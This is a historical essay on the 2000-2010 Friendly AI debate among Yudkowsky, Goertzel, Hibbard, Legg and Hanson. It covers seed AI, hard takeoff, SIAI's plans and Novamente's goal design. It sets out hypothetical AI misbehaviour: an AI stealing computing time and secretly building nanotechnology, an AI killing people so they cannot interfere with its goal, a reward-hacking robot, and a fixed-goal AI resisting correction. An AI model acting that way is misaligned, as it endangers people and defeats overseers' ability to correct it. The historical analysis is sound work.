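# The early Friendly AI debate and the charge that amateur AI projects were reckless

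## The people, the mailing lists and the idea of Friendly AI

The early Friendly AI debate was about the danger of building an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system able to handle the range of problems that humans can. Such a system could learn chess, then bookkeeping, then organic chemistry, without anyone writing a new program for each. The debate took place mainly on internet mailing lists between about 2000 and 2010, among a few dozen regular writers, most of them outside university AI departments. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, and the institute he co-founded argued that a small group might well build an AGI, and that doing so without a worked-out theory of its goals would be fatal. Ben Goertzel, who was trying to build one, disagreed, as did Bill Hibbard, Shane Legg and Robin Hanson, each for his own reasons.

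### A machine that improves itself

The idea goes back to I. J. Good, a mathematician who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1966; later writers usually date it to 1965), he considered a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people needed to make, he wrote, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He still favoured haste, and opened the paper by claiming that the survival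 of man depends on building such a machine early.

Yudkowsky turned the idea into an engineering plan. The reference entry on LessWrong, a community website that grew out of these discussions, credits him with the term "seed AI" for a program that starts with little intelligence and reaches or passes the human level by repeatedly rewriting its own source code without human help. For example, a program whose one skill is making other programs run faster could speed up its own code, then use the time saved to look for further improvements, some of which would make it better at looking. In *Eliezer's Seed AI concept*, a reply to a reader's questions, Yudkowsky (1999) called building such a system his life's goal. He wanted massive hardware pooled over the internet, open-source volunteers able to write a new kind of software, and a computing community willing to do it. He thought the young AI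 would not need a simulated world to grow up in, because it already had a rich environment in code.

A rise from roughly human to far superhuman ability is called a hard takeoff if it takes hours to months, and a soft takeoff if it takes years or decades. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a late and careful statement of his position, Yudkowsky (2013) compares an AI's self-improvement to the chain reaction in a nuclear pile, which depends on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. For an AI, *k* stands loosely for the further improvement that each improvement makes possible. If every gain leads to another half as large, the gains run 1, ½, ¼ and so on, and their sum never passes 2. If *k* is slightly above one, growth compounds steadily, as the world economy's has. If *k* is well above one and each round takes little time, the result is a hard takeoff.

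In Yudkowsky's example of a hard takeoff, an AI rewrites its software and buys or steals computing time. It then works out how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, some of them within seventy-two hours, and uses the proteins to build molecular factories and faster processors. In his slower scenario, AIs do a growing share of the economy's mental work, and growth speeds up gradually until world output takes between a month and a year to double. He took that range from Hanson and attributed the general view to him, but noted that Hanson had not confirmed the description.

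The two sides already differed on this point in 2000. Yudkowsky (2000), in a message headed *"friendly AI" research*, reported that Goertzel was thinking of an AI whose intelligence would increase slowly and which would still operate within a human economy. He hoped to convince Goertzel that a very rapid rise was more likely or, failing that, that it made sense to "overdesign for that scenario". The fallback required much less agreement, since a builder who thinks a very rapid rise improbable can still accept that the design ought to survive one.

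In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used "Friendly AI" as his name for the kind of system to be designed, one that makes real-world plans in pursuit of goals and acts to benefit humans and not harm them, however far its abilities grow. Friendliness in this sense has little to do with a pleasant manner and does not require a copy of the human instinct for friendship. A Friendly system in charge of a city's traffic would send cars down whichever side of the road actually led to fewer accidents, even if its programmers had guessed the wrong side. The definition also rules out such obvious safeguards as limiting a system's intelligence or feeding it false information, because a system that behaves well only for those reasons stops being safe once it becomes cleverer or better informed.

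At a gathering in 2000, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of academic AI, gave an example of how an AI might do harm without malice. As Yudkowsky recalled it, Minsky said that an AI asked to solve the Goldbach Conjecture, an unproved statement about prime numbers, might wipe out humanity to keep anyone from interfering with its work. The goal does not involve people, but killing them is an intermediate step in the plan, and a sufficiently capable planner would find many such steps. Yudkowsky thought the remark elementary and complained that Minsky had not got very far.

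### Where the argument took place

Most of those who took such scenarios seriously in the 1990s knew one another through the Extropians list. The Extropians were a loose movement of technological optimists. The Observer (1995) reported that they included computer programmers, philosophy graduates, researchers, scientists and libertarians, some of whom planned to have their brains frozen at death. According to *The Subculture*, an account of the movement, it grew from a few dozen people to a couple of hundred around 1990, when its leaders founded the Extropy Institute, which hosted the list. The archive behind *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* holds 256,000 messages from twenty years, or about 35 a day. In a later comment on the Roots of Progress newsletter, Max More, a co-founder of the institute, named Hanson, Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom among the participants.

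Far fewer people argued at length about machine intelligence. In *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated the "singularity" with Vernor Vinge, the novelist and computer scientist who had popularised the word. It refers to the point at which smarter-than-human minds would start to drive events. The fifteen messages come from eight people, including Yudkowsky.

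Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST: Singularitarians*, announced a restricted mailing list for people who meant to help bring about the singularity "as fast as possible". He called the Extropians list its parent and repeated three complaints about the older list: too little practical discussion, too many poor messages, and nobody with the resources to act. He expected to relax the entry standards for any interested millionaire, since the movement had more brains than money. Under the charter, questions of philosophy, ethics and morality belonged on the Extropians list.

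SL4, the list on which much of the later dispute took place, followed within a year. Its first message dates from 6 February 2000, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The name stands for "Shock Level Four". Yudkowsky had argued that people cannot think coherently about technology too many levels of strangeness above what they already know, and he reserved the list for the highest level. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, he warned visitors that advanced topics were preferred to "rehashing the basics". *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, a participant's memoir, says that one important topic was whether AGI would be safe or dangerous by default. Yudkowsky argued that it would be dangerous. The memoirist came to agree, but adds that some never did. According to SL4's description in 2004, the list's own chat room always had a dozen or more people in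 it, many of whom also frequented the Extropy Institute's room.

On 27 July 2000 Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel (later Sabine Atkins) founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* quotes the purpose SIAI declared in its tax filings: "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". SIAI therefore intended to build AI itself, and it criticized other AI projects as a would-be competitor. It was based in the Atlanta area until it moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005.

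Goertzel ran the other main venue, the AGI list, which drew people who were designing general systems or hoped to. From 2006 Hanson and Yudkowsky both wrote on the blog Overcoming Bias, and in 2009 Yudkowsky's side of the discussion moved to LessWrong. In 2011 an SL4 subscriber found that LessWrong was about a thousand times as active as SL4 and proposed closing the older list.

All of this was far removed from academic AI. In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Goertzel said he had taken a doctorate in mathematics partly because computer science departments in the 1980s worked on narrow problems. Until about 2002, he said, any attempt to gather a community around what he privately called "real AI" had seemed hopeless. Legg suggested the name AGI when Goertzel was looking for a book title, though Goertzel acknowledges in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that Mark Gubrud, a researcher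 in Maryland, had used it earlier. In that book, *Artificial general intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) reserved the term for work aimed at engineering general intelligence in the short term, and conceded that such work had kept a very low profile among scientists.

In 2006 Goertzel and the futurist Bruce Klein held a first AGI workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, largely at Klein's expense. Goertzel told Muehlhauser that he realised there that many AI researchers had AGI ambitions but kept quiet about them because of the "reputation risk". He had a stake in this account, since he also hoped that a respectable field would bring money to his own projects. A regular conference series followed, starting at the University of Memphis in 2008. Friendly AI had even less mainstream acceptance. As late as 2013 Goertzel doubted that the term would catch on in universities or industry, and he wondered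 whether it had any hidden supporters, as AGI had.

### The five main disputants

Yudkowsky, born in 1979, had no university degree and worked as a research fellow at SIAI. In the late 1990s he wanted the singularity to happen as soon as possible and was designing a programming language in which volunteers could write his seed AI. By 2001 he wanted the first seed AI to be Friendly, and thought this required a theory that nobody yet had.

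Goertzel, a mathematician, had taught at universities in the United States, Australia and New Zealand before entering the software business. He was chief technology officer of the AI company Webmind, and after it closed in 2001 he led Novamente, a company built around his own AGI design. He wanted AGI for what it could do, including defeating ageing. He admired Yudkowsky's work at first, and in an endorsement at the front of Yudkowsky's book he called it "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years".

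Hibbard worked at the Space Science and Engineering Center of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, where he was principal author of software that turns weather and other scientific data into moving three-dimensional pictures. He had a doctorate in computer science and wrote on machine intelligence alongside his job. He wanted intelligent machines that learn to value human happiness, and a public authority to ensure that their makers built them that way. He relied on reinforcement learning, in which a system receives a numerical reward for what it does and learns to act in ways that raise the reward it can expect. If a cleaning robot earns a point for each gram of dust it picks up, it will try different routes and keep those that score well. It may also learn to empty its bag on the floor and pick up the same dust again, because that earns even more points.

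Legg, a New Zealander, worked for Goertzel before taking a doctorate at the University of Lugano under Marcus Hutter, a theorist of idealised learning machines. Legg's 2008 thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, was part of an effort to define intelligence mathematically. He wanted to build a machine that met such a definition, and in 2010 he co-founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. The company later became part of Google.

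Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who had earlier worked in AI research, had no AGI project. He wanted to forecast how machine intelligence would affect the economy, and in 1998 he modelled a world in which computers running scanned human brains could replace skilled workers. No single machine outgrows the rest in this model, and much of his later disagreement with Yudkowsky stemmed from that difference.

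### The charge of recklessness

The charge rests on two claims. The first is that a single project's system, once it began to improve itself, could go from roughly human to far superhuman ability before anyone outside could respond. The second is that nearly all goals are fatal to people when a superhuman system pursues them, because people might interfere, as in Minsky's example, or because they occupy matter and energy that the system can use. If both claims are true, a builder with good intentions but no theory of what the system will end up pursuing endangers everyone. If the first were false, other people and machines would have a chance to contain a bad system, and if the second were false, a careless builder might still get a tolerable result. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky makes the outcome of a hard takeoff depend strictly on the AI's goals, so he did not hold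 that it must end badly.

"Amateur" here meant someone who lacked such a theory. Yudkowsky's example is again the nuclear pile. Before Enrico Fermi's team started the first self-sustaining reaction in Chicago in 1942, Fermi had calculated that the pile would go critical between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium, and the team used neutron-absorbing rods to hold it back. When they withdrew the last rod in stages, the reaction doubled every two minutes, and they shut it down after twenty-eight minutes. With a slightly different balance of neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky remarks that students at the University of Chicago would have been in danger if Fermi had simply stacked bricks to see what would happen. Fermi's understanding of neutrons kept the experiment safe, and a larger budget or a more distinguished staff would not have replaced it.

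A doctorate and paid staff therefore did not exempt a project from the charge, which Yudkowsky brought against Goertzel's company as well as against hobbyists working alone. In the everyday sense of the word, Yudkowsky was more of an amateur than Goertzel. In his own 1999 message about the seed AI, he asked for hardware, programmers and a new programming language, but did not mention what goals the finished system would have.

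## From building fast to Friendliness first, 1996 to 2002

Yudkowsky faced the charge of recklessness over his own AI design before he made it against anyone else's. In December 1998, before SIAI existed, a correspondent told him that building his seed AI would be "extremely" dangerous. Yudkowsky answered that someone would do it eventually, and certainly if "the good guys" did nothing for a few decades. For him, the safety question was who would build it and when. The correspondent had suggested a less hazardous, non-sentient machine with one arbitrary top-level goal, but Yudkowsky believed at the time that fixing an AI's goals in advance was more dangerous.

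### The plan for a seed AI

Yudkowsky had published his design earlier that year as a long web document, *Coding a Transhuman AI*. *SITE*, the message announcing the document, listed "The Prime Directive: No Asimov Laws" among its contents. Isaac Asimov's fictional robots obey built-in laws, the first of which forbids them to harm people. Yudkowsky wanted no such laws in his AI.

A year later, in *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) worked backwards from a finished AI, which he called Elisson, to a task that a few programmers could begin at once. They would first write Flare, a programming language that stores programs in a format anyone can annotate, so that software can record facts about what a piece of code does. They would then write Aicore, a set of general reasoning skills into which programmers would plug modules about particular subjects, such as chess or cash flow. With a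 module about source code, Aicore would find bugs and make software cheaper to write, so companies would adopt it and their programmers would contribute more modules. In time the system would be able to translate any program, including itself, into any language and make it faster. A research team would then turn it into Elisson, which could redesign itself.

Yudkowsky thought two full-time programmers could start, one on Flare and himself on Aicore. They would need about $100,000 to begin and $300,000 to be sure of lasting three years. He allowed four years to attract a substantial number of users and six for everything else, which gave a target date of 2010, though he preferred 2005. Once a test version looked promising, the institute would quietly rent a supercomputer, perhaps for a few days and a couple of million dollars. He expected Elisson to pass through the human level quickly. It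 would then develop molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom), probably within a couple of days, using a small laboratory in the institute's basement. The machines would multiply in secret until they could disable nuclear weapons and stop riots, after which nobody would have to die.

When SIAI opened in July 2000, Yudkowsky added a note that much of this was obsolete. He now thought a private team might build the seed AI in three stages, with fewer resources and without first creating an industry.

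He argued for haste because he expected nanotechnological weapons to destroy the world if nobody intervened. At the current rate of progress, he expected nanotechnology around 2010, AI in 2020, and uploading, the transfer of a human mind to a computer, in 2040. He concluded that AI had to arrive ten years early and that people could not be picky about what kind of singularity they got.

The plan recommends choosing between actions by multiplying the probability of each possible future by its value and adding the results. Yudkowsky said that he never did the sums and only compared rough magnitudes, but a small example shows how omitting a possible future can change which action scores higher. Suppose that haste raises the chance of a singularity from 45 to 55 per cent and cuts the chance of a nanotechnological war from 30 to 20 per cent. Count a singularity as +1, a war as −1 and anything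 else as 0. Haste then scores 0.55 − 0.20 = 0.35, and care scores 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15. Now suppose that the AI kills everyone in nine out of ten singularities if its makers hurried, and in five out of ten if they took care, and count that outcome as −1. Haste then scores 0.055 − 0.495 − 0.20 = −0.64, and care scores higher, at 0.225 − 0.225 − 0.30 = −0.30.

Yudkowsky's illustration of the method has just two outcomes, "nanowar" and "Singularity". He defined failure as an event that destroys all intelligent life in the solar system. Human extinction would not meet that definition if a superintelligence survived, although he added that billions of deaths would probably count as at least a partial failure.

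The plan left Elisson's goals to the engineers. Yudkowsky's nightmare was that a board of directors would lose its nerve at the last moment and demand "unworkable Asimov Laws". He wrote that the decision belonged to whoever knew most about the AI, which at the time was him, because such a person was unlikely to do anything blatantly suicidal. He did not want voters or governments to decide it, and he wanted the project to be ready to move to Australia or China, or to go underground, if legislators got in the way. He was not much worried about rivals, because he thought anyone bright enough to build part of Aicore without his help was bright enough to work out where it would lead.

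### Why the AI was to find its own goals

Bostrom had argued the opposite to him in December 1998. Bostrom said that some very intelligent people are very wicked, and that a superintelligence might recognise what is good without caring to do it. He therefore thought designers should build in strong moral drives and a moral system that places great value on human survival.

Yudkowsky (1998) called this exactly the wrong answer. Programmers who told an AI to value human survival would have to define "human", and might do so too rigidly. The AI could then keep people alive for billions of years while forbidding them to upload themselves or even to relieve their boredom. Mistakes in the original goals would either cancel out or build up as the AI grew, and nobody could say which. He gave imposed goals a one per cent chance of producing a paradise in a case where the alternative was extermination.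 He thought programmers should instead make the AI look for correct answers, whatever those turned out to be. When Bostrom said that people would in any case want it to be kind to them, Yudkowsky replied that making sure of this would be just as immoral as torturing children to death. He conceded that there would be a real problem if superintelligences turned out not to be bound by morality, but added, "I don't see any way of finding this out short of trying it".

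Yudkowsky kept part of this argument after he gave up the position it supported. He still believed that a slightly wrong statement of human values could be disastrous, but he no longer believed that an AI without such a statement would find the right values by itself.

In February 1999 Yudkowsky offered Bostrom what he called a formal result in support of that second belief. It begins with an AI that has no goals. Let *p* be the unknown probability that some goal has nonzero value. If none does, every action is worth zero. The expected value of an action *a* is therefore *p* × V(*a*) + (1 − *p*) × 0, where V(*a*) is its value if something does matter. Suppose two actions would be worth 10 and 4 if something matters. If *p* is 0.01, their expected values are 0.10 and 0.04. The first action ranks higher for any *p* above zero, just as it does when something certainly matters, so the AI can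 always act as if something matters.

The AI was to work out the rest from general knowledge. If it had learned that thinking about a goal usually helps to achieve it, it would value thinking about the unknown goal, though nobody had given it that goal directly. Yudkowsky called goals that arise this way "Interim" goals and contrasted them with "Arbitrary" ones, which programmers impose at the start and must protect with special code. He admitted that his example was trivial.

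The algebra shows that the AI can ignore the possibility that nothing matters, but it does not determine what V is. An AI with no goals has no more reason to begin by valuing human lives than by valuing their absence, and multiplying both by *p* does not favor either. The AI can use knowledge of the world to work out how to achieve a given end, but Bostrom objected that this knowledge may not make the AI want that end.

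Yudkowsky soon weakened the claim. In another message from February 1999, he conceded that such an AI might come to believe in objective morality, subjective morality, self-preservation or whatever its programmers told it, depending on its design and what it knew. A month later he said that he had completely separated Interim goals from the idea of objective morality. The AI only had to assume that each choice had a "most correct" option. After these concessions, the design could still produce an AI that acts, but there was less reason to expect it to act well.

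Bostrom also proposed a compromise in which the AI would start with respect for human rights as a value, but could change its mind if it discovered an objective morality that said otherwise. Yudkowsky said he could be happy with this as the outcome of the debate, but he would rather shape what the AI knew than what it wanted. He thought an AI with both imposed goals and goals of its own might go insane if they conflicted. In *Comparative AI disasters*, Yudkowsky (1999) compared two AIs that differed in only one respect. One starts with the fixed goal "maximize joy", with no recorded justification for it and no way to ask for one. The other has no fixed goal and works out Interim goals.

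By September 2000, Yudkowsky had mostly accepted Bostrom's compromise. He now agreed, as he had not two years earlier, that programmers could give an AI default goals to use if life had no objective meaning. He was confident that he could build a Friendly AI because his own goals had the same abstract structure as those he meant to give it.

### The design in *Creating Friendly AI*

The book-length text that SIAI launched in June 2001 abandons the view that kindness to humans would be immoral but keeps the objection to rigid definitions. Its design starts by distinguishing a supergoal, which the system pursues for its own sake, from a subgoal, which it pursues only because it predicts that the subgoal will serve a supergoal. For example, a traffic system whose supergoal is to prevent injuries may adopt the subgoal of lowering the speed limit on a certain road. If the lower limit turns out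 to cause more injuries, the system no longer has a reason for the subgoal and drops it.

Ordinary planning programs already worked that way. The unusual step was to treat the supergoals as uncertain too. The system takes its programmers' statements about what it should want as evidence about something they were trying to describe, much as a thermometer reading is evidence about the temperature. Bostrom (1998) had suggested a related idea, that a superintelligence would be able to figure out what people's moral terms mean and how they intend them to apply to particular cases. If so, nobody has to write down a perfect definition of "human" in advance.

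"Causal validity semantics" extends this treatment from the programmers' words to the whole process that gave the system its goals. The programmers had an intention, put it into words, and turned the words into code. Something can go wrong at each step, and the system should give no authority to any part of its goals that results from what the programmers would consider a mistake.

Suppose a programmer wants the traffic system to reduce injuries, but types an instruction to reduce *reported* injuries. A system that pursued the instruction as written could succeed by blocking calls to the police. The Friendly system tries to work out what the programmer meant. Suppose it starts by treating the two meanings as equally likely, and the typed words are nine times as probable if the programmer cares about reports. The odds are now nine to one in favour of reports. The system then finds notes in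 which the programmer complains that too many injuries go unreported, and estimates that such notes are a hundred times as probable if the programmer cares about the injuries themselves. The odds become a hundred to nine in favour of injuries, or about 92 per cent. The system doesn't block any calls, and asks the programmer which meaning is right. When the programmer confirms the slip, the system traces the faulty line of code to it, treats the line as a damaged copy of the real goal, and replaces it.

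A system with the fixed goal of reducing reported injuries would have a reason to prevent that correction, because the corrected system would let more reports through. The correction serves the goal in the Friendly design, because the goal was always whatever the programmer had meant. The 2001 system checks its goals against the reasons people had for giving it those goals. The fixed-goal AI of 1999 could not do this because it had no recorded justification for wanting joy.

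Yudkowsky answered a standard objection in the same way. Sceptics would take a short definition of Friendliness and find a loophole that led to a disaster like the one Minsky described, with an AI killing everyone for the sake of a mathematical proof. He replied that the example alarms people only because they already know the behaviour is unfriendly. People make such judgements using a great deal of mental machinery that no one-paragraph definition contains. If an AI could fully understand that machinery, there might be no need to compromise on the design.

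Typing errors are easy for the repair mechanism to correct, but Yudkowsky also described a "truly perfect" Friendly AI that would do the right thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was. If a later researcher wrote a better book, *Creating Friendlier AI*, based on an entirely different philosophy, this AI could redesign itself to match. He presented it as an ideal, and left open whether an AI so sensitive to philosophical argument would have a more fragile morality. The repair mechanism can also correct a wrong goal only if the part of the system that interprets people's intentions is sound. If that part is wrong about what "intend" means, or about whose intentions count, the system will judge its goals by the wrong standard and find them satisfactory.

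Hibbard published a critique of the design in 2003, and Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, revised the part that describes what Friendliness is.

The 2001 text was mild about other AI projects. Yudkowsky expected the most advanced ones to have the brightest researchers, who would be most likely to handle the problem. In his chapter on policy, he gave a minus sign to both government regulation and relinquishment, the deliberate abandonment of a technology, and a plus to "selective support". SIAI also issued guidelines recommending features that AI designers might soon need. All this assumed that people who are good at making a machine intelligent will also be good at noticing what it might do to them. Yudkowsky had said something similar in 1999 about anyone able to build part of Aicore. His own career was poor evidence for the assumption, because he had worked on seed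 AI for several years while arguing that its makers should not ensure its kindness.

### The reversal of late 2002

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes coming to think that noticing the problem was not enough. In late 2002 he looked back at his AI proposals of 1997 and realised that, so far as they were coherent enough to do anything, they would have killed him and everyone else. He credits this realisation to an insight into optimization, the process of searching a large set of possibilities for those that satisfy some criterion. The outcomes people would want are a very small part of that set, and a powerful search that is not aimed at them will almost certainly miss them.

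A builder's chance of succeeding by luck depends on how small the target is. If a tolerable future needed twenty independent features, each with an even chance of turning out right by luck, a builder who did not know how to secure any of them would succeed about once in a million attempts. If three features were enough, the chance would be one in eight. The essay asserts that the target is small without arguing for it. Yudkowsky says that when he tried to explain this to other builders, they asked how he could be so sure that they wouldn't win the lottery.

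Yudkowsky had seen one man react to a similar discovery, after persuading him that he could not make an AI safe by finding the right measure of fitness for an evolutionary algorithm, a program that breeds solutions by random variation and selection. The man lamented that his carelessness had almost destroyed the world. Yudkowsky thought this confession too flattering, since it made the person confessing so important. But he also refused to excuse himself on the grounds that he had never had any code to run, because he had intended to build the AI and switch it on.

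Neither form of confession would have changed his plans. He writes that for six years he had not been "updating", meaning changing what he did in response to what he had learned. His main example is that in 2001 he had already noticed the problem of Friendly AI and still did not stop. He gives two reasons. First, people in the field respected those who were writing code, or would start as soon as they had funding, and lost respect for anyone who said "I'm not ready to write code". He had absorbed this attitude. Second, he had never really believed that the singularity could go wrong. He thought nanotechnology might wipe out humanity, but he assumed that if people lived to see a superintelligence, it would be too smart to be corrupted.

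Yudkowsky's demand for theory before code follows from his conclusion that a builder who does not know how an AI's goals produce its behaviour also does not know how bad a mistake would be, and so cannot sensibly estimate the risk of going ahead. His own arguments for accepting the risk had been careful and clever, but he now thought that only his ignorance had let him make them. Being the most responsible of several projects was no protection either, since "I was not being graded on a curve". He decided that the one rule that would have saved him in 1997 was to refuse to proceed until he knew positively that the ground was safe. From then on he applied that rule to other people as well.

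The essay was written six years after the events, and its author had a reputation to consider, but the older documents support much of it. The messages to Bostrom contain the argument for letting an AI find its own goals, and in the 1999 plan, nanotechnology is the danger and the singularity is the rescue. He also seems to have been less confident at the time than he remembered. In 1998 he wrote that he hoped and prayed that an AI's reasoning would converge on the right answers, and that he had no idea where it would end up if it didn't. He had described the possibility of disaster and gone on planning as before, which fits his complaint that the possibility had never been real to him.

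A commenter on the essay quoted a statement Yudkowsky made on 9 December 2002, close to the time of the reversal. Yudkowsky said he would like to see organisations working on human intelligence enhancement, and would gladly give them his ideas if somebody put up at least a hundred million dollars a year and resolved the legal problems with the FDA, the American drug regulator. He added that SIAI was "for Artificial Intelligence" because humanity was not giving enough attention to support such work and computers kept getting faster. The commenter could not tell whether Yudkowsky wrote this before or after he changed his mind. The text fits either reading, since Yudkowsky still felt the pressure of time and described AI as the route left when there was no money for enhancement, but did not mention his old designs or any decision to stop. The date of late 2002 therefore depends mainly on his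 own recollection.

Other readers disputed the rule itself. Legg, who co-founded DeepMind two years later, commented on the essay that anyone who tries to solve Friendliness without a concrete AGI design will probably miss important things. He also expected the solution to take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a group that insisted on it would be unlikely to get there first. Yudkowsky replied that the two problems cannot be separated. He described Friendliness research as AGI research that excludes unstable designs, and said that "do the right thing" cannot be added to a finished machine. His reply addresses the charge that he was ignoring design, but not the concern about how long the work would take. Legg pointed out that Yudkowsky's was one small group among many, attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods. If it did not finish first,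 he wrote, it was unlikely to affect the future of humanity.

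## Goertzel's Novamente and the prediction that it would kill everyone, 2000 to 2005

Yudkowsky's rule against building without a theory applied most directly to Goertzel, who already had a design and a team of programmers. The two had been exchanging comments on Friendly AI since 2000. That October, Yudkowsky wrote that they were postponing a fuller discussion until he had read the documents on Goertzel's design and Goertzel had read his unpublished chapter on Friendliness. Goertzel's company had gone out of business by the time Yudkowsky's book on Friendly AI came out in June 2001.

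### Webmind, 1998 to 2001

A week after Webmind closed, Goertzel (2001), in *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams*, described how he and five co-founders had set out to create and sell the world's first truly intelligent computer program. Their seed money, from the family of one founder, the former Wall Street analyst Lisa Pazer, would last about three months, so they planned to use pieces of the unfinished program to predict financial markets from the news. Wealthy readers of a Wall Street Journal column then invested, though few of them understood the design. A partner in the first venture-capital firm to back Webmind recommended it to others as a "cocktail party investment" that would make them rich if the machine worked and let them tell people about an interesting swindle if it failed.

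The design followed Goertzel's psynet model, in which a mind is a large population of small programs that recognise patterns in one another and create new programs. The team grouped these programs into modules for reasoning, language, evolutionary learning, and feelings and goals. At one point the company had 130 staff, 60 of them in Brazil under Cassio Pennachin. Pennachin had answered an online advertisement as a 21-year-old student and offered to work for a month without pay.

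At the start of 2001 all the modules ran together for the first time, on many machines. The system had hundreds of interacting parameters, and nobody knew the right settings. It was also hundreds of times too slow to teach, so the team could not run experiments that would have helped find them. One of the Brazilian engineers then rewrote the most critical parts of the system, which had more than 750,000 lines of code, in about 5,000 lines.

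Webmind ran out of money before anyone could properly try the faster version. An overseas media company withdrew from a deal after eight months of negotiation, a later round of investment fell through, and Webmind closed on 2 April 2001. In its bankruptcy announcement, the company said that an engine with "true human-level intelligence" was scheduled for completion in mid-2002, and Goertzel thought the engine was three-quarters finished.

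A handful of Americans and a few dozen Brazilians kept working without pay. Two other employees left to build thinking machines on their own. One of them, working in his apartment in Bulgaria, expected to need three months. Goertzel wrote that if no new investor appeared, his own group might finish the program in its spare time and release it on the internet "like a Napster with a mind", a reference to the popular file-sharing program. He did not discuss whether releasing it would be safe.

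Goertzel had nevertheless thought about the danger. In *Quasiperiodic Ben-blather*, a January 2001 message to Yudkowsky, he guessed that AIs might well end up indifferent to people, even if their makers programmed the first ones to be warm and friendly (Goertzel, 2001). He suggested that indifference might be an "attractor", a state towards which a system moves from many different starting points. Yudkowsky asked what forces would create such an attractor. At the time, Goertzel was more pessimistic than Yudkowsky about whether a friendly machine would stay friendly.

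### The Novamente design

Goertzel looked for other ways to pay for the work. In June 2001, *Cognitive Bioscience* (Goertzel, 2001) presented his plan for a biotechnology start-up, which he expected to be much easier to fund than pure research, and mentioned a new non-profit body that could take donations for AI. Novamente, the successor to Webmind's engine, never had anything like Webmind's staff. By December 2004, the project had still not secured significant research funding and was supported mainly by small businesses that used parts of the system in specialised software, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Research* (Goertzel, 2004), a message to the SL4 list. Goertzel wanted a small group of programmers and scientists working on AGI full-time. His non-profit institute was appealing for $80,000 to build, by the end of 2005, a version of Novamente that controlled a character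 in a simulated world and could talk to others there. The institute was looking for both volunteer and paid programmers.

Novamente stored knowledge as a network of nodes and links. One node might stand for dogs and another for animals, with an "inheritance" link between them to record that dogs are a kind of animal. Most concepts had no node of their own but were patterns across many nodes and links. Novamente learned mainly by two methods. Probabilistic term logic derived new links from old ones. Given that Rex is a dog and that 90 per cent of dogs bark, for example, the system could conclude with a probability of about 0.9 that Rex barks. The Bayesian optimization algorithm bred small programs, kept those that scored well and estimated which combinations of parts had made them successful.

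Readers of the draft book on Novamente told Goertzel that the design had too many parts and that these two methods would not be enough. He agreed that it was complicated but said he had not found a simpler design that looked workable. He thought the methods would almost surely suffice if the second could learn programs of 500 to 1,000 elements. These readers doubted that Novamente would ever be intelligent, whereas Yudkowsky's objection applied only if it became intelligent.

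Goals were nodes too. The simplest was to increase the satisfaction of a PleasureNode, a loose equivalent of the brain's chemical and electrical pleasure signals. Goertzel expected this goal to produce many others, because maximizing pleasure over the long run requires learning what leads to it, much as a child who wants sweets may learn to do chores.

### Values that might survive rewriting

Goertzel accepted much of Yudkowsky's worry. In his May 2002 essay *Thoughts on AI Morality*, Goertzel (2002) called a hard takeoff plausible and said that this alone made the morality of AGI more urgent. He asked which values would last in a machine that kept rewriting itself, and how its builders could give it values they liked.

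Goertzel answered by distinguishing basic values from derived ones. Nearly all people value human life, he argued, but they disagree fiercely about what this implies for abortion or capital punishment, and the specific rules vary between cultures. He expected the same of machines. In his theory of mind, abstract concepts sit above concrete ones and strongly control them, and he thought complex systems tend towards this arrangement. He considered "Be good to humans" too concrete to go at the top. Yudkowsky had put it there and treated more general aims as means to it, an order that Goertzel thought a self-modifying AI would soon overturn. He wanted the most general values at the top, with kindness to people taught as one of their consequences.

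Some of Goertzel's general values were easy to program. A system can measure whether it is creating new patterns, knows a diverse set of them, and has preserved old ones that were useful to it. Goertzel made the PleasureNode respond to all three. Other values, such as life and the happiness of living beings, were hard to program because a young Novamente would have no concept of life or happiness to which a programmer could attach a reward.

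Goertzel considered waiting until the system had formed those concepts and then linking them to the PleasureNode by hand. But each concept would be spread over many nodes and hard to find, and linking it might change it. He preferred training, in which teachers would directly raise the system's pleasure when it was in the presence of living things and happy people. This would work much better if Novamente had sight and hearing good enough to recognise a happy person, but it had neither, and Goertzel had put off that work for at least a couple of years.

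Under Goertzel's proposal, the values most likely to survive were those that protected people least. A machine can create and preserve patterns without any humans, and Goertzel himself noted that a system might become superhuman at mathematics and weather analysis without learning to tell whether a person was happy. The hard values had "at least a prayer of survival" if they sat beneath suitable general ones. The evidence from human cultures is also weaker than it looks. Goertzel acknowledged that all people share a biology, which may be why basic human values have lasted, but a program that can rewrite itself has nothing comparable to keep its values stable.

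Goertzel had made a stronger case against Yudkowsky's alternative two months earlier. In *Novamente goal system*, Goertzel (2002) showed the SL4 list how Novamente could approximate Yudkowsky's goal hierarchy. A programmer would keep feeding activation to a goal named MaximizeFriendliness and encourage the system to represent its other goals as special cases of it. Yudkowsky had argued that such an AI would remain Friendly because it would make every change to itself in order to be more Friendly. Goertzel replied that it would sooner or later make a change that slightly impaired its judgement of what was Friendly, and would then use that judgement to choose the next change.

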